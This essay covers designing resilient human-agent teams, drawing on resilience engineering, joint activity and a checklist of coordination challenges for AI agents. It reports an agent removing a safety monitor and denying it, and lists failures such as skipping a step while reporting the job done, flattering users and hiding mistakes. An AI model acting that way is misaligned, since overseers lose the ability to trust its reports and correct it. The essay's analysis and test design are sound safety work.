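# Designing human-agent teams that stay resilient

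## Joint human-agent systems and the meaning of resilience

A joint human-agent system is a group of people and AI agents that designers build, and judge, as a single unit. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. Given a broken website to repair, it may read the error logs, try a fix, look at the result and try another. The engineers who set it the job, watch it work and step in when it goes wrong belong to the same system as the software does. (Older research on teamwork often applies the word "agent" to any team member, human or machine.)

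Interest in such mixed units predates AI agents by decades. Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2011), traces it to nuclear power and other industrial control work in the 1970s, where computers were shifting the operator's job from physical to mental work. Companies often introduced these computers badly, and Baxter gives the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example. This interest led to cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and their machines together. Resilience engineering, which shares two of its founders, grew out of safety engineering and studies how systems keep working through events nobody planned for. The design of resilient human-agent teams draws on both fields.

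### The unit of design

Cognitive systems engineers call a human and an agent working together a joint cognitive system. In *Joint Cognitive Systems*, Hollnagel and Woods (2005) give a method for analyzing such systems, from one person at one machine to a whole organization. Hollnagel calls a system cognitive if it can control what it does, and joint if it consists of two or more systems considered together, at least one of them cognitive. A person using a tool is therefore a joint cognitive system, as are two people working together, but a person alone is only a cognitive system.

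Hollnagel defines the joint system by what it does, and puts the performance of the whole ahead of the interaction between its parts. The system's boundary depends on its purpose and on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst asking why a website stayed down all night would include the agent, the engineer on call and whoever set the agent's permissions, but would need a wider boundary to explain why the company had only one engineer on call.

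Satellite navigation in cars shows what goes wrong when designers judge the parts one at a time. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, collected 158 news reports of separate catastrophic incidents involving navigation devices. One tourist drove a rental car across a beach and into the Atlantic; a family on a dirt road spent four days stranded in the Australian outback. Missing data about the road, such as its surface or current condition, contributed to more than 24 percent of the incidents. (News stories favor the strange and the serious, so the collection is a better guide to how these incidents happen than to how often.)

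In a hypothetical incident of this kind, the device and the driver would each pass a separate test. The device correctly finds the shortest route on its map. The driver can steer, brake and read a road sign, and has reasonable grounds for relying on a device that has been right for years. The car still gets stuck in sand, because the device picked the route without data on the surface and the driver, who could see the surface, had stopped picking routes. Lin and colleagues do not put all the blame on drivers, and they consider the usual remedy, a start-up notice telling people to pay attention, ineffective. Among other changes, they propose separate interfaces for tourists and locals, which requires designers to consider what each kind of driver is likely to know.

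In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a hypothetical expert program whose builders cared only that its answers were usually correct. Its user does little besides enter data and catch bad answers, and can only accept or reject what the program produces. Users who are responsible for the outcome but afraid to overrule the program may end up accepting every answer, while others may find reasons to reject every answer. Woods also drew on analyses that treat the machine and the person as two decision makers in series, where the machine raises an alert and the person decides whether to believe it. In those models, the pair can perform significantly better or significantly worse than the machine alone.

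A detector can do very well when tested alone and still work poorly with a person. Suppose a monitor catches 99 percent of real faults and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of healthy readings, and one reading in a thousand is a real fault. Out of a thousand readings, about 51 will set off the alarm, and only about one of those will be a real fault. The person who has to answer the alarms will reasonably start to ignore them. Woods instead defined the system as the human and machine together, and called it effective when the two together do better than either could alone.

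As Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) define it in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, the work such a unit does is joint activity only if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. They took the term from the psychologist Herbert Clark's study of conversation. Two researchers who each write half a paper and join the halves at the end are working in parallel, as are two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms. A driver leading another home in a convoy is engaged in joint activity, so she has to slow down, pass up the complicated shortcut, and tell him if she means to drop out. Klein and colleagues call the usually unspoken agreement behind such duties the Basic Compact, and call the shared knowledge that makes it workable common ground.

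By this standard, a driver and a navigation device form a joint cognitive system but barely engage in joint activity, since the driver's actions affect the device little beyond making it recalculate after a missed turn. An agent that repairs a website alongside an engineer comes much closer to joint activity, because each may undo or block the other's work within minutes. Designers can make considerable progress by considering this mutual dependence alone, without settling whether software can intend anything. Klein and colleagues list resilience as one reason people take on joint work, because parties with different knowledge consider more possibilities and catch one another's errors.

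### Four senses of resilience

Resilience has several technical meanings, and a team can be resilient in one sense but not in another. *Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) groups the uses of the word under four ideas: rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability.

Rebound means recovering from a shock and returning to the earlier state. For example, a hospital department has a very bad Saturday night, but waiting times are back to normal by Monday. Robustness is the ability to absorb disturbances without losing performance. A robust department expects bad Saturday nights, rosters extra nurses and keeps a backup generator, so patients notice nothing. This kind of robustness covers disturbances that someone anticipated. Psych Safety's *Resilience is a Verb*, a summary of Woods's later thinking, uses the word resilience only for what a system has left to draw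 on when it meets a disturbance nobody designed for.

Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines graceful extensibility as a system's ability to stretch by finding new ways to adapt when a surprise pushes it to the edge of what it can handle. Suppose a factory explodes and an emergency department receives more burn victims in an hour than it has beds, a situation no roster covers. Staff turn a corridor into a ward, call in surgeons from elsewhere, send patients with sprained ankles home and change the order in which they treat people. They have changed the department's resources, working relationships and priorities rather than just working harder. Software operators do something similar when a failure is completely new to them. According to Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), they work out what to do as they go and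 alter the system until it functions again.

Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep doing this over the long run, as conditions change and old ways of adapting stop working. Woods's 2015 paper ties it to architecture, the way a network of units is put together. A department might handle one disaster very well by relying on a few veterans, then handle the next badly because they have retired. Surfing Complexity's *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021) contrasts sustained adaptability with systems that adapt to one environment and later collapse when some feature of it changes.

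For human-agent teams, the relevant senses of resilience are graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. Rebound describes an outcome but not how a team achieved it. Robustness is essential, and engineers already know a good deal about how to provide it through backups, safety margins and wider testing. But a robust system can still be brittle, and the two properties are easy to confuse because both concern how a system responds to difficult events. On a graph of performance against the difficulty of events, robustness is how far the line stays level, and brittleness is how steeply it falls once events exceed what the system can handle. Engineers can spend years extending the range of events a system can handle without making the drop beyond that range any more gradual.

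No one knows exactly where the edge is, either. Woods argues that it moves, that the people responsible for a system tend to be overconfident about it, and that events beyond it are cases in which the designers were wrong about what could happen, not just rare draws from a known distribution. That limits how much a probability estimate can help.

Woods describes three ways graceful extensibility can fail, and each has a counterpart in a mixed team. First, a system may use up its ability to respond while trouble is still spreading, which he calls decompensation. Second, its members may work at cross-purposes, each pursuing a sensible local goal that makes the others' jobs harder. This can happen to an agent and an engineer who are both competent and busy, without either making an identifiable mistake. Third, the system may stay with a plan that the evidence no longer supports. He thinks this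 happened before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, when managers under schedule pressure discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

### The argument for joint design

The case for designing people and agents together, and for being slow to remove the people, runs as follows.

1. Every system has limits, because its resources are finite.
2. Events beyond those limits keep coming, because the world keeps changing.
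3. A machine may be unable to tell that its model of the world no longer fits the world.
4. People have often covered that gap, by noticing the mismatch and improvising.
5. Removing the people may therefore remove adaptive capacity that the system needs.

Woods bases his theory on the claims about limits and surprise, which he applies to organisms and organizations as much as to machines. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, he recalls that he has been pointing out since 1987 that autonomous systems are brittle in risky settings, and that others have played the problem down because they expected the next advance to overcome it. A critic can accept that limits always exist and still doubt that they matter much, since events may rarely reach an agent's limits if they are far enough out. Woods's answer has to rest on the uncertainty about where those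 limits are, and on his finding that systems as designed are generally more brittle than their owners realize.

The premise about machines and their models has the longest history, and its modern form differs from the original. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950. In the 1954 revision, he wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn would be "completely literal-minded." He illustrated this with the story of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He gave a separate warning about machines that can learn, comparing them to the djinnee in the bottle, which makes its own decisions and is not obliged to make the ones we would have made or would accept.

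Woods (2025) restated the danger more broadly in a set of slides from December 2025, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. He describes a literal-minded system as one that cannot tell whether the world in its model is the world it is actually in. It does the right thing for the modeled world and so may do harm in the real one, as when a navigation device sends a car down a road that has washed away. He adds that the harm grows with the authority people delegate. His version also covers learning machines, including today's AI agents, which Wiener's phrase, read strictly, would exclude. But it turns the premise into an empirical claim, because a given agent may be able to notice a mismatch in one situation and not in another, whereas inability to learn was a fixed property of a kind of machine.

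Woods bases the premise about people on studies of practitioners at work in hospitals, military units and computer operations. The systems they ran were brittle but failed less often than their design would suggest, because people in various roles saw trouble coming and stretched to meet it. When they succeed, outsiders see only a system that works, so a manager looking for savings may cut the slack, experience or staffing that made it work. Woods limits the claim to "some" people in "some" roles, so it does not support the idea that any human in any loop will make a system resilient.

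People supplied the adaptive capacity in the past, but this does not show that nothing else could, which is why the conclusion includes "may." Woods himself holds that engineers can build graceful extensibility into systems with autonomous capabilities, and his theory does not limit it to humans.

### The case that the gap is closing

Opponents of the argument start from this gap. The automation that Woods and his colleagues studied for most of their careers followed fixed rules and stopped or made mistakes in situations the rules didn't cover, whereas current agents improvise. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, wants humans to keep final authority but acknowledges that AI systems can now complete tasks in some unanticipated situations where earlier automation could not.

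AI agents can also complete long tasks. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that models can complete in a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Length is the time a skilled human needs, and a model's 50 percent horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. According to emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, that horizon has doubled roughly every seven months. It was two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and around 12 hours, more than a working day, for Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

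An agent's ability to complete long tasks is indirect evidence that it recovers from errors. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that never corrected its mistakes would have to get each step right about 99.65 percent of the time to finish half the time. An agent that errs more often but still finishes half the time must be finding and repairing some of its own mistakes, which used to be much of the reason for having people on the team.

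People can also make a system less resilient. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the tendency to over-rely on an automated system even when other information contradicts it. A supervisor who does this adds delay and formal approval but little else. Woods's 1985 paper acknowledged that a badly matched human and machine may perform worse together than the machine would alone. The premise that every system has limits also applies to the supervisor, who gets tired, has limited attention and may be overseeing several agents at once. On this view, a designer who keeps people in the system to make it resilient could be adding its most brittle component.

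Much of the disagreement is about what completing a long task proves. METR's tasks have right answers fixed in advance, so an agent may meet many small surprises while the task as a whole stays within what its designers foresaw. Defenders of joint design can therefore read the rising horizon as growing robustness, meaning that agents handle a wider range of foreseen conditions while the drop in performance outside that range remains unmeasured. Their opponents can reply that an agent able to work around a hundred small surprises has at least some of what it needs for a large one, and that nobody has shown the average human supervisor to be better placed. The rising horizon fits both readings equally well. A test that could separate them would put the same agent, with and without its people, through events that neither the agent nor the people had prepared for, and the result could easily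 differ between a cockpit and a server room.

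## What an agent must do to share goals and work as a team member

An engineer and an agent repairing the same website at the same time have to coordinate, however well the agent works alone. Joint activity has four requirements. The engineer and agent must agree to work together, an agreement called the Basic Compact. Each must be able to predict roughly what the other will do and to redirect the other. They must also maintain common ground, the knowledge they share.

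Klein and colleagues use an example from brain surgery to show how much two people can leave unsaid when they meet these demands. A resident anesthesiologist saw that the patient's heart had slowed, treated it and paged his supervisor, who came back to find the heart beating too fast. The supervisor remarked on the fast rate, and the resident replied that it was better than a slow one. A stranger would have learned almost nothing from this exchange, but the supervisor could tell that the original problem had been a slow heart, and the two could start looking for the cause.

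### Where the four requirements come from

In Herbert Clark's account of conversation, speakers have to take turns, follow each other while preparing their own replies, and keep showing that they have understood. Klein and colleagues extended this account to relay races, driving in traffic and high school football coaching, partly because conversation is a poor model for following a plan or taking orders from a leader. The same limitation applies to AI agents, because people usually instruct an agent by chatting with it, but the agent may then carry out a plan for hours with nobody signaling understanding or confusion.

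The parties to the Basic Compact commit to relaxing some short-term goals for the sake of longer-term ones, and they have to renew that commitment as the work goes on. They may suspend it for a good reason if they signal that they are doing so. For example, a driver rushing someone to the hospital turns on the hazard lights to warn other drivers that the car may not follow the usual rules for a while. Similarly, an agent that has to skip code review to stop an outage can announce it first.

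Predictability comes largely from shared routines. When two people know the routine well, one can infer from the other's silence that nothing is wrong, because the other would have called at the first sign of trouble. This inference is unreliable with an agent that might also be silent because it has crashed or classed the trouble as minor.

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002), the other main precursor, reduced the requirements for the machine to two properties, observability and directability. Observability means that people can see what an agent is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to step in. Christoffersen and Woods wanted designers to build in both from the start.

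Observability supports both predictability and common ground, so the two lists overlap a good deal. But Christoffersen and Woods describe what a machine must provide to its users, while the four requirements apply to everyone on the team. For example, an engineer who reverses a decision that the agent is relying on has to tell the agent, just as she would tell a colleague.

### Ten challenges as a checklist

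In 2004, much the same group of researchers broke these requirements down into ten challenges in making automation a team player. They intended the list partly as a blueprint for designing and evaluating systems, and a designer can turn each challenge into a check. The failures and checks below apply to a present-day agent that helps maintain a website.

| Challenge | What failure looks like | A check to run |
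|---|---|---|
| Keep the Basic Compact | The agent lacks permission for one step, skips it and reports the job as done | Revoke a permission midway and see whether the agent reports the gap before it finishes |
| Model the other parties | The agent restarts a server while an engineer is working on it | Have an engineer begin a conflicting repair and see whether the agent notices and adjusts |
| Be predictable | Users cannot guess what the agent will do next | Pause several runs, ask users to predict the next action, and count correct answers |
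| Be directable | The agent continues under its old limits | Change a limit midway and count the actions that break the new one |
| Reveal status and intentions | The agent's account omits or denies something it did | Compare the account with a log that the agent cannot edit |
| Interpret signals | The agent treats "hm, wait" as a passing remark | Give it hesitant or half-finished replies and see whether it slows down |
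| Negotiate goals | The agent pursues a goal that no longer makes sense | Remove the reason for the task without changing the instruction |
| Plan collaboratively | The user can only accept or reject a finished plan | Alter one step and see whether the agent revises the steps that depend on it and keeps the rest |
| Manage attention | One serious warning arrives among forty routine messages | Plant one serious fault among routine events and time how long a person takes to notice |
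| Control coordination costs | The agent asks questions that it could answer by opening a file | Compare the time people spend answering, checking and waiting with the time the agent saves |

In 2004 few agents tried to read an operator's signals, but current agents have the abilities that several of these checks require. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that interpret ambiguous prompts, plan work in several steps, explain themselves and revise their own output. Such an agent has a fair chance of passing the checks on interpreting signals and planning collaboratively.

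Honest reporting is harder to count on. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). One incident doesn't establish a failure rate, but it is a good reason to check an agent's account against a separate log.

Lou and colleagues also warn that AI can be too eager to meet users' expectations, which gives users false confidence. This matters most when goals are negotiated. An agent that accepts every change of plan will seem cooperative, even if it never mentions that the new goal conflicts with the old one. Because an agent's behavior depends on its tools, permissions and instructions, passing a test in one workplace is weak evidence that it would pass in another.

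### How common ground is built and lost

Common ground has three layers. The first is what the parties bring with them, such as general knowledge, professional conventions and some idea of each other's habits. The second is the history of the work, including which options are no longer available. For example, a surgeon cannot undo a cut, and an engineer may be unable to reverse a database change. The third is the present state of the work, which often makes the next move obvious to everyone looking at it.

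A language-model agent is usually strongest on the first layer, since its training covers many conventions. It is often weak on the second. An agent that starts a new session without notes from the last one can see the state of the files, but it may not know that the team tried the obvious repair yesterday and had to reverse it.

The parties can have different knowledge, although reconciling their points of view takes extra effort. They do need to know each other's roles, routines, skills, goals, and what Klein and colleagues call stance, which includes fatigue, time pressure and competing priorities. Stance is easy to overlook with an agent on the team, because an engineer who was relaxed at ten may be handling two other outages by noon without giving the agent any sign of it.

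Klein and colleagues regard some loss of common ground as inevitable. Team members see different data, receive orders without reasons, lose contact, or never find out how busy the others are. The loss they examine most closely is confusion over who knows what, which they call the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. It goes like this:

1. One party believes that another has some piece of knowledge.
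2. The other party does not have it, and does not know that it should.
3. So the other party does not ask for it.
4. The first party takes the lack of a question as confirmation.

They illustrate it with a lecture. Gary could not travel to Vienna to repeat a talk he had given in Scotland, so his colleague Dave agreed to go, and Gary asked his production associate, Veronica, to send Dave the presentation. She sent only the slides, but Gary had meant everything he used in the talk, including a separate file of handouts for an exercise. He found out the day before the trip, and only because he noticed that Dave was still preparing material he should already have received.

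An agent can fail in the same way, since it can't request a document it has no reason to think exists. The errors also compound, because once the engineer assumes that the agent has read the incident report, she interprets everything it does in that light and explains away early signs that it hasn't.

### How the parties repair it

Clark describes four steps that a message has to pass through: the recipient attends to it, perceives its contents, understands it and acts on it. It is fairly safe to infer an earlier step from a later one, because someone who has acted on a message has probably read it, but inferring a later step from an earlier one is risky. An engineer who puts a note in an agent's instructions knows that the text was available to the agent, but knows very little about whether the agent understood it as intended.

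Klein and colleagues doubt that having the recipient repeat a message back in its own words does much good in general. Veronica would have described what she was sending only if she had been unsure, and in that case she would have asked. This objection is weaker for software, because a designer can make an agent state its understanding before every consequential task, even when it is sure. But the person still has to read each statement and notice what is missing, and she may stop looking after fifty correct ones.

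The wording of questions also matters. In a flight simulator, researchers gave airline crews a fuel leak in one wing, a fault so unlikely that one crew suspected the gauge. Its captain reasoned that a real leak would unbalance the plane, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The plane was handling badly, but he was keeping it level and assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. An engineer who asks an agent whether a deployment went well can get a similarly true but unhelpful answer if the agent hit three errors and worked around them. She would learn more by asking what happened that the agent hadn't expected.

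Klein and colleagues conclude that Gary could best have avoided the mix-up by explaining his overall intent, which was for Dave to run the same program in Vienna. Knowing this, Veronica could have worked out that the handouts belonged in the package. A recipient who knows the purpose of a request can fill gaps that the sender did not notice.

### When the purpose of an instruction lapses

The purpose of a plan can also get lost as the plan passes between team members. On a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami, the airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and air traffic control. The next control center received the new route without the reason for it, rejected it, and put the plane back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming that the controllers knew about the storms. But the controllers lacked full weather information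 and were thinking mostly about other traffic. The dispatcher, who had about 30 other planes to look after, never learned that anyone had reconsidered the route. The storms trapped the plane, it circled until fuel ran low, and the crew flew through the weather to land.

That case involved only humans, but the same thing can happen less noticeably with an agent. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday a server's disk is 95 percent full, and an engineer tells an agent to delete log files older than 24 hours, every hour, until she says otherwise. She wants to stop the site from crashing but doesn't say so because it seems obvious. At noon a colleague attaches a much larger disk, so the instruction no longer serves a purpose, but the agent keeps following it.

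At 9 a.m. on Wednesday the security team discovers that an intruder broke in at 3 a.m. on Tuesday. The oldest surviving log dates from 9 a.m. on Tuesday, so the record of the intruder's first six hours is gone, and each run deletes another hour. The agent has done exactly what the engineer asked. It could have checked the free disk space at any time, but it didn't know why she wanted the logs deleted, so it had no reason to think the figure mattered. She took its silence to mean that all was well.

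The agent would also have been wrong to decide on its own on Monday that the deletions were pointless and drop the task. That would have saved the logs, but the company might also have had a privacy rule that required it to delete old records, and the engineer would have gone on believing that the agent was following that rule. It would have been better for the agent to pause, report that the disk now had plenty of space, and ask whether to continue. Pausing would have done no harm while the disk was nearly empty, and the agent could have resumed the deletions later, whereas it could not restore deleted logs.

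A better instruction would have helped too. If the engineer had told the agent to delete old logs only while the disk was more than 80 percent full, it would have stopped on Monday at noon. That condition would not be enough if the new disk filled up during the security investigation, because the agent would start deleting logs again. If the engineer had also explained the purpose of the deletions, the agent could propose moving the logs elsewhere instead.

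By then the team has two legitimate goals, keeping the site up and preserving evidence, and someone has to decide between them, a process called goal negotiation. "Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" (2004) calls for agents that can convey both their current goals and the ones they might adopt, so that the right people can take part. Here the agent would have to tell the engineer and the security team what it is trying to achieve, what has changed and the downsides of each option. The paper contrasts this with conventional planning software, which takes in a set of goals and produces a complete plan as if it covered every situation.

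### A developer's written version

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes a version of this requirement. The October 2026 revision makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The company defines that faithfulness as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them," as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also updates the chain of command for conflicting instructions, in which OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to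 both.

The log example falls between two errors that OpenAI's updated Model Spec describes, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The first is purely literal obedience, which wastes a model's abilities in the cases that people did not fully anticipate. The second is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgment with the model's. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the person reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

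Other parts correspond fairly closely to the Basic Compact. OpenAI wants the model to make its actions legible, support correction and shutdown, and voice its disagreements. The model must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or doing it indirectly. It must also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

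Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, highlights an example of common ground with several people. A user tells ChatGPT in one conversation that she is pregnant, and in another asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The model should leave out the pregnancy. It needs to keep track of what each party knows, because her colleagues don't share its common ground with her.

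A written standard doesn't guarantee the behavior it describes. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons, so a model learns little from them about hard cases. The log example would be a harder test if the privacy rule were real and the engineer were asleep.

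The Spec also covers only half of the Compact. OpenAI can train its models to be faithful to a user's intent, but it can't require the user to explain that intent or to mention that the disk has changed. Lou and colleagues consider this a central difficulty because people often struggle to state their own goals. Employers who deploy agents can address it more easily, for example by requiring a reason and an end date for any standing instruction.

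### When to ask

If an unclear purpose is the problem, an agent could simply ask about everything. How often it should ask depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the agent has misread what the person wants, *L* the cost of going ahead wrongly, and *c* the cost of asking. If the answer settles the matter, asking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose answering a question takes the engineer two minutes, and losing the logs would take up ten hours, or 600 minutes, of the security team's time. The agent should ask if there is more than a 1 in 300 chance that the deletions no longer serve their purpose. If a bad file name would take three minutes to fix, the agent should ask only if there is more than a 2 in 3 chance that the name is wrong. A single confidence threshold for both cases would therefore be badly wrong in at least one of them.

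Answering questions also takes more of a person's time as the number of agents grows. If an engineer supervises 20 agents, and each asks three questions an hour that take two minutes to answer, the engineer needs 120 minutes to answer one hour's questions. A badly timed question can cause mistakes. Klein and colleagues cite research on aviation accidents in which air traffic controllers asked pilots for information during a checklist, and the pilots then left out critical steps. An agent can reduce the burden by looking for the answer first, saving minor questions for a natural break, and interrupting only about actions it can't undo.

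Questions are one of several ways that coordination takes time and effort. Klein and colleagues list the time one party spends waiting for another, the effort of each handoff, the work wasted before everyone learns of a change, and the added difficulty of diagnosing a fault when many parts are involved. They point out that a 400-meter relay team uses four runners. With 24, each runner would be fresher, but the team would lose more time in the handoffs than it gained. A designer who splits a job among a dozen specialized agents faces a similar trade-off.

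Planning together can prevent some of these questions by exposing misunderstandings before anyone acts on them, but only if the plan stays open to change. The 2004 paper describes understanding, problem solving and execution as incremental, negotiable and always tentative, so a user who changes a step is doing a normal part of the work.

An agent that asks less also has more room to take initiative, provided that the initiative serves the user's goal. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 182 people checked encyclopedia articles for factual errors with four versions of a chatbot built on GPT-4o Mini, completing three trials with each. The first version only helped to correct errors. The second also supplied sources unasked. The third also simplified the text unasked, which worked against the user's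 aim. The fourth did not help with factual errors but implied that it could fix spelling. The second and third versions both took initiative, but only the second did so in a way that suited the user's aim. A designer can use the same setup to find out whether users object to an agent's initiative in general or only to initiative that gets in their way.

### Teammate or tool

Some researchers object to calling any of this teamwork. The 2004 researchers themselves held that no automation that existed then or was expected soon could enter fully into the kind of Basic Compact that people have with each other. They thought some agents might eventually manage a restricted form of it, as a young child or a novice does. Klein and colleagues make a similar comparison to a five-year-old who helps with the dishes, which changes the adult's work from washing plates to watching the child.

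Part of their pessimism was about competence, including brittle, literal-minded interpretation, poor anticipation and insensitivity to nuance. Agents have improved a great deal in these areas since. The doubt about commitment is harder to answer. Attig and colleagues draw on evolutionary theory, in which cooperation means giving something up so that someone else can benefit, and repeated dealings, kinship or reputation keep it stable. It is hard to say what an agent gives up when it helps, or what it loses when it breaks an agreement. Lou and colleagues raise a related practical problem. An AI cannot be entirely responsible for a decision, so a team that includes one has to agree on who is responsible.

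The argument for calling a machine a "teammate" is based on how people behave. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, observe that a pilot treats an autopilot as part of the controls but would recoil from a dangerous mission in which an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman. Both machines make decisions on which the pilot's life depends, but the pilot also has to believe that the drone will help when needed. Lyons and colleagues think this kind of close cooperation draws on social habits that people evolved in groups, and they expect people to coordinate more fluently with a machine when those habits come into play. They also concede that the distinction between automation and autonomy depends on the observer, since both are algorithms.

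These positions are compatible if "team member" describes duties rather than an inner state. A designer can test whether an agent signals before it drops a task without deciding whether it ever promised to finish. The term still affects users. Lou and colleagues worry that people who refuse to accept AI as a team member will underuse it. But people who accept it too readily may expect loyalty or discretion that nobody has tested. It seems safer to tell users which duties the agent has been shown to perform in tests, and to name the person responsible for its work.

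### Whether adaptable agents become less predictable

"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" (2004) raises a second difficulty with its own program. An agent that adapts more is harder to predict, and a person who can't predict it may stop adapting to it. This trade-off is awkward for resilience because a team that meets a surprise needs its members to do something new.

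Attig and colleagues provide some evidence from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on limited hints. Ninety-four students played two rounds each with a human, with a rule-based program derived from human play, and with a program that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. They then rated each partner from 1 to 6 on the 14 statements of the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, such as whether the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve. The human averaged 4.1, the rule-based program 3.7 and the reinforcement-learning program 2.4. On the predictability statement, the human and the rule-based program both scored 3.7, and the reinforcement-learning program scored 2.3.

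The students learned whether each partner was human or artificial before giving their ratings, which may have affected the small gap between the human and the rule-based program. That knowledge can't easily explain the large gap between the two programs. However, the learned program had trained only with the rule-based one, and programs trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes with others, so the students may have rated it lower as much for playing badly as for being hard to understand. Neither program could explain its moves in words, whereas a language-model agent can.

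Explanation seems to help. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were twice as likely to accept a planner's proposal to reroute a drone when they could see the reason for it. An earlier link between how much people trusted the planner and how often they complied also disappeared, perhaps because they were now judging the reason itself. But compliance is useful only when the proposal is good, and an agent can give a persuasive reason for a bad route.

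The other way out is to decide what has to be predictable. The 2004 researchers recommended policies, limits that people can set and change while an agent is running, without rewriting its code or relying on its cooperation. An engineer who knows that the agent will never touch customer data, and will always announce a restart, can let it improvise the repair itself. (How to display such an agent's activity, and how to override it, are design problems of their own.)

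Attig and colleagues also developed a Teaming Perception Scale, nine statements about whether the person felt part of a team. They tested the two scales with 409 participants across three studies. They left the teaming scale out of the third, in which 133 drivers rated Tesla's trip planner, because they reasoned that a route planner shows too little agency for anyone to feel teamed with it. The cooperativity scale had an average internal consistency of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1, which is very high. The teaming scale's weak point was its three statements about the person's own contribution, whose consistency was only 0.37 to 0.50 in the card game. That is too low for a designer to learn much about whether people feel they are doing their share.

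Both scales measure how cooperation feels to the person, and cooperativity ratings correlated strongly with how competent people thought their partner was (0.74 on average). An agent that flatters its user and hides its mistakes could therefore score well for a long time. A designer who uses these scales should also run the checks on behavior, and look most closely at any agent that people rate highly but fails to report a skipped step.

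## Mapping who depends on whom before dividing the work

Designers need to know who will rely on an agent, and for what, before they can decide what it should report or which corrections it should accept. Who relies on it for what depends on how designers divide the work. Traditionally, they list what people and machines each do better, then assign the tasks accordingly.

### Dividing tasks by who does them best

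The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up the best-known list of what people and machines each do well in 1951, for a report on air traffic control. They credited people with noticing faint signals, recognizing patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, and machines with speed, force, repetition and doing many things at once. Engineers call such a comparison a Fitts list, and they call assigning tasks to people or machines function allocation. The idea of dividing work by strengths is still popular. Tony Stentz led the third-place team in the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest run by a US defense research agency. According to The Robot Report, he described an arrangement in which the robot and its operator each stick to their own strengths.

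Levels of automation refine the list by letting a person and a machine share a task. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the person. In between, the computer suggests an action, or acts unless the person vetoes it. Sheridan and two colleagues later extended the scheme so that designers could pick a separate level for each stage of a task. An agent might then gather logs alone but only suggest a repair. Some systems also change level while running.

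A level of autonomy shows how much the machine does, but not what the person needs from the machine to do her own part. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) therefore calls levels of autonomy incomplete and insufficient as a model for designing complex teams. Suppose a company has an agent detect bad configurations and an engineer repair them. The engineer now needs to know which files the agent has checked, and the agent needs to know when she is halfway through a repair, or it will report her unfinished work as a new fault. Neither need existed before the company split the job. Christoffersen and Woods use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged.

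Levels are still useful. Zhou, Meijer-Irons and Murillo (2026) used them to decide how much AI should do at each stage of qualitative analysis, based on how risky the stage was and how much effort it took to check the AI's output. In their case study, this led to a deliberately interdependent workflow. Levels are also a convenient way to record decisions once someone has worked out the dependencies, because they are easy to write down as permissions.

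### Coactive design, step by step

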